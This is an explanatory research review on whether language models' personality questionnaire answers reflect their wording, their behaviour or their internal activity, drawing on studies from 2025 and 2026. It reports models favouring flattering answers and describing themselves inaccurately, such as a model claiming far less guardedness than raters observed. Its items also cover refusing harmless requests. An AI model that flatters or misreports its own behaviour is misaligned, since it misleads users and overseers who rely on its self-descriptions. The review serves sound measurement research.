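A model may give high or low numbers whatever the item says, like a rater who tends to agree with any statement. Suppose model A gives 4 out of 5 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", and model B gives 2 to both. Model A then scores higher on both items, even though they have opposite meanings. It would seem more anxious than model B if the test used only the first item, and calmer if it used only the second.

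Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. For each trait, they correlated respondents' average answers to the ordinary items with their average answers to the reverse-keyed ones. These correlations ranged from −.69 to −.82 in people, as they should for items with opposite meanings, but from .61 to .81 in models.

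If an answer is the sum of a trait, a habit and random error, and trait and habit are unrelated, the correlation gives the habit's share of the lasting differences between respondents:

*share due to habit = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2*

For Neuroticism this is (1 + .68) ÷ 2 = 84% in models and (1 − .82) ÷ 2 = 9% in people. Five of the models had given the same number to every item, but the correlations stayed positive without them. They also stayed positive without reverse-keyed items containing words such as "not", which models sometimes misread.

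This result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the wording explanation. If differences between models followed the meanings of the items, opposite items would correlate negatively, as they do in people. The models' habit of answering opposite items the same way also explains why some scales look reliable. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the more weakly a model's answers to different items correlated (r = −.95). The average correlation between items was .61 on scales with few or no reversed items and about zero on balanced scales.

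Serapio-García and colleagues found reliable scales with a Big Five questionnaire from the same family, and a likely reason is that they gave the models personas. Answers can then vary with the character described, whereas models without a persona differ mainly in how they use the rating scale.

Some models lean towards agreeing with items and others towards disagreeing, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that the habit comes from training models to please their users. The habit is weaker in the most capable models they tested, but still present. Answers can also depend on the layout of the scale. When Zheng and colleagues reversed the order of the options on a Big Five questionnaire, the agreement between the two sets of answers was .40, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

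A habit of agreeing with most items could also contribute to the large component that Plisiecki and colleagues found. Two of the items most strongly tied to it are about feeling overwhelmed by one's emotions when upset and considering the people at work to be friends. These have little in common except that a model with this habit would agree with both. The habit can't explain why the component also depends on how flattering an item is.

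### Giving the flattering answer

Song and colleagues' models scored high on kindness and concern for others, and low on power and neuroticism. This is not surprising, since companies train models to be helpful and harmless. A preference for flattering answers could explain much of the structure within a single model, because nearly all items about agreeableness are flattering and most items about neuroticism are not.

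A preference for socially desirable answers explains correlations across models only if it is stronger in some models than in others. Plisiecki and colleagues' ratings suggest that it is, because social desirability was the property most strongly related to the component they found.

Reversed items don't remove this preference. A model that favours flattering answers will deny worrying and claim to keep its cool, as a calm person would. Meyer and colleagues' calculation therefore counts the preference as part of the trait. So even the 10 to 19% of the differences that the habit didn't explain may partly reflect how strongly each model favours flattering answers.

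### What a fair test needs

A direct test would correlate models' answers for every pair of items and then check how well the items' similarity in meaning predicts those correlations. Researchers have done this many times with people's answers, but no published study appears to have done it with models' own answers.

Several studies come close to testing whether language models' answers follow the wording of the items. Plisiecki and colleagues predicted how each item related to one component, not how items related to each other. Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts*, asked GPT-4 how similar items from eight scales were in meaning. The median similarity between two scales correlated at .73 with the correlation between people's scores on them, but the researchers didn't compare GPT-4's judgements with its own answers to the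 items.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, gave three models some of a person's answers to a survey and had them predict the rest. A much simpler program did the same by choosing whichever answer had an embedding closest to one the person had already given. The models consistently outperformed this program on a survey about automated vehicles, but did no better on one about light electric vehicles when only a fifth of the answers were known. In that case, the program's predictions reproduced the pattern of relationships among the questions slightly better, scoring .95 out of 1 against .87 to .91 for the models. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl think the models may rely on general similarity in meaning when they have little other information. That is plausible, but two methods can do equally badly for different reasons, and the models were imitating people rather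 than answering for themselves.

The choice of item pairs matters most in a direct test, because the explanations often predict the same result. The table shows what each explanation would predict for four pairs. The last two pairs are simplified from research on psychiatric symptoms and on self-ratings.

| Pair of items | Meaning | People's answers | Agreeing with everything | Flattering answers |
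|---|---|---|---|---|
| I worry about things; I keep my cool | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| I feel comfortable around people; I make people feel at ease | Strongly positive | Probably weaker | Positive | Positive |
| I sleep badly; I get headaches | Near zero | Positive | Positive | Slightly positive |
| I am assertive; I am overbearing | Positive | Mixed | Positive | Negative |

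A single pair of items can't show why models' answers correlate. If models that report sleeping badly also report headaches, they may have learned a fact about people, or they may just agree with both statements. Adding the item "I sleep well" would help distinguish these explanations, because if it correlates negatively with headaches, agreement can't be the reason. The result would still be evidence only of what the models have learned about people, not of complaints of their own, since language models don't sleep.

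Each item also needs several paraphrases, preferably written by different people, to check that a correlation doesn't depend on a shared phrase. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) warns that measurements of models' personality change with paraphrasing, the order of the items and the earlier conversation. The paraphrases should be equally flattering, which Song and colleagues' rewritten items may not have been. New items would be better than well-known ones, because models can often name the construct a well-known item measures.

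The similarities in meaning between items should come from people's ratings, or from a method that separates opposite meanings from similar ones. Ordinary embeddings place opposite items close together, and a model that agrees with everything produces positive correlations between them. The wording would then seem to predict the answers well, but only because both the embeddings and the answers failed to reflect that the items are opposites.

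Researchers could start with the answers that Plisiecki and colleagues have published, which include those to a 60-item Big Five questionnaire in which half of the items are reverse-keyed. The 60 items form 1,770 pairs. With 39 complete sets of answers, chance alone would move each correlation up or down by about .16, and the real uncertainty is larger because some of the models are closely related. A weak match between the correlations and the items' similarity in meaning would therefore be hard to interpret.

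## Whether language models' answers match their behaviour and internal activity, 2025–2026

A model's answers could follow the wording of the items and still be true. If models that write long replies also tend to offer help nobody asked for, then true answers to "I give long answers" and "I offer extra help" should correlate across models, however similar the two sentences are. To find out whether the answers are true, researchers need a record of what the models do, which is D'Andrade and Shweder's third table.

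Language models' self-reports could fail to match their behaviour in two ways. The models that describe themselves as cautious may not be the ones that act cautiously, or two traits may be correlated in the self-reports but not in the behaviour. Either mismatch can occur without the other, as it can when people rate people. The systematic distortion hypothesis is about the correlations among traits, but most of the recent research on models compares self-reports with behaviour on single traits.

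### Building the table

Newcomb's counsellors could record only what they happened to see at camp, whereas researchers can give every language model the same tasks, repeat them, and keep the full replies.

To find out whether models that write a lot also correct their users, researchers could send each model 50 short factual questions and count the words in the replies. They could then send 50 other messages, each containing a mistake, and record how often the model points it out. Across models, they could correlate the average word count with the percentage of mistakes pointed out. Doing the same for many behaviours would fill the table. The two sets of messages should be different because corrections add words, so measuring both behaviours in the same replies would link them by arithmetic alone.

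The coding rules must not reuse the questionnaire's trait words. If coders rate how "talkative" and how "sociable" each reply is, the overlap in meaning between those words, which may have shaped the self-reports, will also shape the record of behaviour. The self-report and behaviour tables could then match even if the behaviours were unrelated. "Ends by asking the user a question" is a safer category than "sociable". Coders should also be able to record several behaviours in one reply, since allowing only one label can hide correlations.

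Simple counts of phrases can also mismeasure behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) counted phrases such as "I can't" and "seek professional" as signs of refusal, but human raters judged that models using more of these phrases held back less (r = −.42). A reply that recommends a doctor may also answer the question in full.

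### A questionnaire written for language models

A model's Big Five scores may fail to match its behaviour because the Big Five was designed for people. Psychologists chose words like "talkative" and "anxious" to describe people, and chatbots may differ from one another in other ways. Contreras tested this explanation by writing 300 new items about things that some models do more than others, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with users. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. The factor analysis used the 240 agree-or-disagree items and kept 100 of them in five factors: Responsiveness, Deference, Boldness, Guardedness and Verbosity.

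To observe behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 messages, five times each, which gave 2,500 replies. In one message the user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes, and in another the user asks when the Roman Empire fell. Three language models rated all the replies on five statements, one for each factor, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same statements. The table shows the correlations between the models' average scores from each source.

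| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and model judges agreed at .51, which would be very unlikely if the models all behaved alike or the ratings were mostly noise. The models' self-reports reflected almost none of what people and judges agreed on. For guardedness, unreliable ratings can't explain this. People's ratings had a reliability of .62, so a perfect self-report could have correlated with them at about .78, but the actual correlation was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than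 average.

Verbosity was the only trait on which models' self-reports and people's ratings converged. The two correlated at .40 (95% interval −.18 to .70), or .71 after correction for unreliability, but much of the correlation comes from one model, GPT-5.4 Nano. Its self-reported verbosity was 3.7 standard deviations below average, and people also rated it the least verbose of the 25 models. Leaving it out lowers the correlation from about .35 to about .11 in the standardised scores that Contreras prints for each model, which differ slightly from those behind the .40. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words in a model's replies.

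The disagreement is now harder to attribute to human trait words not fitting models. These items described what chatbots do, and some closely resembled the statements that people rated, which should have made agreement easier. For instance, one item was about giving more context than the user asked for, and the matching statement was about giving more information than the user asked for. Contreras also wrote items that describe a situation and ask which of four replies the model would give. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the agree-or-disagree items about the same subjects (average r = −.07). Both kinds of item were written for models, so the vocabulary of human personality can't explain the mismatch between them.

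But a different questionnaire might do better. Twenty messages are a small sample of behaviour, and some of the factor names fit their items poorly. All 26 Deference items are reverse-scored, so a model gets a high score for disagreeing with them. One item is about often encouraging users who are working through a difficult problem. A model that denies doing this isn't obviously deferential, so there is little reason to expect people to rate it that way.

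### How the five traits go together

Contreras compared self-reports with behaviour one trait at a time, but readers can calculate the correlations among traits from the scores printed for each model. The correlations for people's ratings are approximate, for the reason just given.

| Pair of traits | Self-reports | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness, Deference | .43 | .05 |
| Responsiveness, Boldness | −.63 | .49 |
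| Responsiveness, Guardedness | −.28 | −.75 |
| Responsiveness, Verbosity | −.24 | .44 |
| Deference, Boldness | −.28 | .09 |
| Deference, Guardedness | −.64 | −.22 |
| Deference, Verbosity | −.20 | −.24 |
| Boldness, Guardedness | .21 | −.47 |
| Boldness, Verbosity | .16 | .44 |
| Guardedness, Verbosity | .09 | −.32 |

The two columns correlate at about −.1. Models that described themselves as more responsive also described themselves as less bold, whereas people found the more responsive models bolder. With only 25 models, a correlation that is really zero will typically vary by about .20 in either direction, so the smaller correlations could easily be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a change from −.63 to .49.

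The correlations in the self-report column seem to come from models' habit, found by Meyer and colleagues, of agreeing or disagreeing with items regardless of their content. The items within each factor are all scored in the same direction, with agreement lowering a model's scores for Responsiveness and Deference and raising its scores for the other three traits. A habit of agreeing should therefore produce positive correlations between Responsiveness and Deference and among the other three traits, and negative correlations between the two groups. All ten correlations have the predicted sign. If the habit is the main cause, the structure of these self-reports comes neither from the models' behaviour nor from the meanings of the items, and a questionnaire with a proper balance of items scored in each direction might match behaviour better.

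People's ratings have a different pattern. Responsiveness, Boldness and Verbosity correlate positively with each other and negatively with Guardedness. The models may actually behave this way, because a model that writes fuller replies has more room to be specific and original. But each person rated a reply on all five statements, so someone who liked it may have rated it favourably on all of them. The statements for Responsiveness (responding to the user's specific situation) and Guardedness (holding back from fully engaging) also overlap in meaning, and these two traits correlated at −.75. These are still trait ratings, which D'Andrade and Shweder would not have accepted as a record of behaviour.

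### Model judges as raters

Many researchers now have language models rate replies because it is much cheaper than paying people. A model judge was trained on a great deal of text about which traits go together, so it probably has something like an implicit personality theory. It may also have learned the same ideas about assistants that shape the self-reports it is supposed to check.

Contreras found some evidence of this for Responsiveness, where self-reports correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. The difference remained after Contreras controlled for the replies' length, formatting and exclamation marks. This may be because developers train models towards similar ideas of a helpful assistant, and a model uses this idea both to describe itself and to judge others. But the difference could easily be chance, since its p-value is .042 and it is the only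 significant one among five traits.

There is clearer reason for caution about the judges' ratings of verbosity, which correlated at .87 with the number of words in the replies, compared with .44 for people's ratings. The statement being rated was that the reply gave more information than the user wanted, which need not be true of a long reply to a hard question. The judges seem to have relied heavily on length, which is easy to see, while people also considered what the user had asked for.

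No judge in this study rated a model from its own developer. This guards against favouritism, but not against beliefs that models from every developer share, and such beliefs would also make the judges agree.

The risk is greater when researchers want to know how traits correlate. The judges received all five statements in one prompt, so a judge that rated a reply as guarded could mark it down for responsiveness as a result. Using a separate judge for each trait, with different replies, would prevent this. But two judges may still base their ratings of different traits on the same feature. If one gives long replies higher scores for effort and the other gives them higher scores for warmth, models that write long replies will score high on both.

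### How likely a model is to give a certain reply

Song and colleagues needed no judges, because they scored models by the probabilities of prewritten replies, five for each of 104 real requests. People with a certain questionnaire profile had tended to say that certain replies resembled their own thinking, which linked those replies to values or Big Five traits. A model's score for a trait was

*score = average over requests of the average log-probability of the replies linked to the trait*

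They then ranked the traits within each of eight models, once by the questionnaire and once by these scores. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Reply probabilities and long questionnaire | .31 | .26 |
| Reply probabilities and short questionnaire | .28 | .11 |

So the questionnaires gave largely similar rankings of a model's traits, but these rankings corresponded much less closely to the replies to which the model assigned high probability. The results for single models vary too much to be informative. For the longer Big Five questionnaire, they range from −.50 to .90, and chance can easily produce a spread that wide when there are only five traits to rank.

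Reply probabilities are an imperfect measure of behaviour. A reply's log-probability falls with every word, so a trait whose replies happen to be long will score low in any model. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability of one half, a reply of 50 tokens has a log-probability of about −35 and one of 100 tokens about −69. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis using the average log-probability per token, and the questionnaires still agreed with each other significantly better than with the replies. The prewritten replies also differed somewhat from what the models would have written. When the researchers mixed them with ten replies the model had generated for the same request, the most probable prewritten reply typically ranked fourth out of 15.

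The same measure worked better for people: their questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they identified with, even for participants whose data the researchers had not used to link replies to traits. This shows that the replies and the questionnaires have something in common. But saying that a reply resembles one's own thinking is another self-report, so the test did not compare people's questionnaire answers with their behaviour either.

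The two measures differed more when the models were given personas. Song and colleagues told seven of the models to answer as, for example, a man, a woman or someone over 80, and checked whether their values shifted in line with real differences between such groups in Europe. The match, measured by a cosine, averaged .60 for the longer values questionnaire and −.03 for reply probabilities. On the questionnaire, the models imitated the two age groups closely (.95 for people aged 20 to 39 and .89 for those over 80) but women hardly at all (.06). For the same two age groups, the cosines for reply probabilities were only −.26 and .05. The cosines for reply probabilities were −.59 for men and .62 for women, which is what one would see if both personas shifted the probabilities in much the same way, since men's and women's actual values differ from the average in opposite directions.

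These comparisons concern which traits are strongest within one model, so they don't test the correlations among traits, meaning whether models that score high on one trait also score high on another. One result does connect the mismatch with wording, since average agreement with reply probabilities rose for both values and the Big Five when Song and colleagues used less obvious versions of the questionnaire items.

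### Ratings compared with internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared models' ratings of themselves with probes, which are readouts trained on that activity. They used eight models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, all much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and four states they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity.

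To make the wellbeing probe, Martorell and Bianchi had a model answer roughly 20 neutral questions twice, once with instructions to be happy and once with instructions to be sad. While a model processes text, its activity at each point is a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists separately for the happy and sad answers and took the difference, after adjusting for how much each number varied. In a simplified example with two numbers and no adjustment, suppose the happy average is (3, 1) and the sad average is (1, 1). They differ only in the first number, so the probe uses only that number. If the activity is later (2.5, 4), the score is 2.5.

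Each model then had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was, with a separate question for each. They removed each question before continuing, so it could not affect later turns. Each rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability that the model would answer with each. The subjects here are 1,000 moments in one model's conversations, whereas Contreras's were 25 different models.

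On single traits, the ratings hardly matched the probes' readings of the reply just before the question. A rise of one standard deviation in the probe score went with a rise of only .02 to .11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. When the researchers took the probe reading after the question, just before the model answered, the figures were .09 to .33. The question itself typically changed the readings by 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply changed them just as much. Asking a model about its state during a conversation therefore disturbs that state. The closer match after the question may be partly an artefact, because the probe may be detecting the number that the model is about to give.

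Martorell and Bianchi also correlated the four ratings with one another and did the same for the four probes. Of the three studies, only theirs set out to compare correlations among traits.

| Pair of states | Ratings | Probes before the question | Probes after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing, interest | .34 | .52 | .28 |
| Wellbeing, focus | .42 | −.05 | .16 |
| Wellbeing, impulsivity | .10 | −.25 | −.26 |
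| Interest, focus | .44 | −.02 | .24 |
| Interest, impulsivity | .11 | −.53 | −.17 |
| Focus, impulsivity | −.03 | −.27 | −.14 |

They concluded that the probes don't explain the correlations among ratings for four of the six pairs. Wellbeing and interest each correlated with focus more strongly in the ratings than in the probes, and each correlated with impulsivity positively in the ratings but negatively in the probes. Focus and impulsivity correlated in the probes but not in the ratings. This pair counts as explained only because the test looked for pairs whose correlation was stronger in the ratings than in the probes or had the opposite sign.

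D'Andrade and Shweder's method, the matrix correlation, gives a milder result. The ratings column correlates at .60 with the probes before the question and .88 with the probes after it. But five of the 24 possible orders of the four states give a correlation of at least .88. Nearly all of the match comes from impulsivity differing from the other three states.

All six correlations are higher in the ratings than in the probes after the question, a difference that a matrix correlation does not show. Something seems to push the ratings up and down together. The model may give higher numbers in some conversations. A general preference for pleasant answers would explain the results less well, since it should make happiness and impulsivity correlate negatively. The effect is weaker in larger models. In the largest Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, impulsivity correlated at −.24 with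 wellbeing and −.46 with focus.

The meanings of the words may also have contributed. The questions about interest and focus both asked about "this conversation", and the two words are close in meaning. Their ratings had the highest correlation of the six pairs (.44), although the two probes were unrelated before the question. The systematic distortion hypothesis would predict this pattern. But ratings of wellbeing and focus correlated almost as highly, though those words are less alike in meaning, and nobody collected judgements of how similar the four words are.

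The ratings also corresponded poorly to the states they named. The rating followed its own state's probe more closely than any other probe in only nine of the 32 combinations of model and state. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the wellbeing rating had an association of .77 with the interest probe and .10 with the wellbeing probe. Martorell and Bianchi tested whether similarity between probes could account for this by checking whether a rating followed another state's probe more closely when that probe resembled its own. Similarity in the probes' directions explained about 3% of the variation in how closely ratings followed other states' probes, and the correlation between the probes' scores explained about 11%. These percentages don't measure how much of the correlation among the ratings the probes explain.

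### What a probe can establish

A probe can separate happy from sad answers using a model's internal activity, but the model itself may not use that difference. To test this, Martorell and Bianchi added the probe's direction to the activity while the model was working, which researchers call steering. A model judge rated replies as happier after steering towards happiness, and similar steering moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. The models therefore seem to use something along these directions when they answer, but a comparison with random directions weakens this evidence. In two models, the researchers also steered in 20 random directions, and the probe's direction had a larger effect than all of them for only four of eight ratings.

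A probe can't show that a model feels anything. It was trained on answers from models told to sound happy or sad, so it may detect only the tone of a text. Martorell and Bianchi accept this but argue that a rating that doesn't even follow the tone of the model's last reply is a poor measure of its state. Their argument is reasonable for single traits.

It is less adequate for the correlations among traits, because researchers choose the words that define each probe. The instructions for a focused assistant called for precise steps and following through, and those for the opposite of an impulsive assistant called for sequencing and clear plans. Following either set would produce rather similar answers. The probes for focus and impulsivity pointed in partly opposite directions, which may reflect how the models work or only how the researchers described the two states. If the descriptions are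 responsible, the table contains an implicit personality theory that it was supposed to exclude. Researchers could check this by having several people independently write instructions for one state each, without knowing the others, and seeing whether the probes still correlate in the same way.
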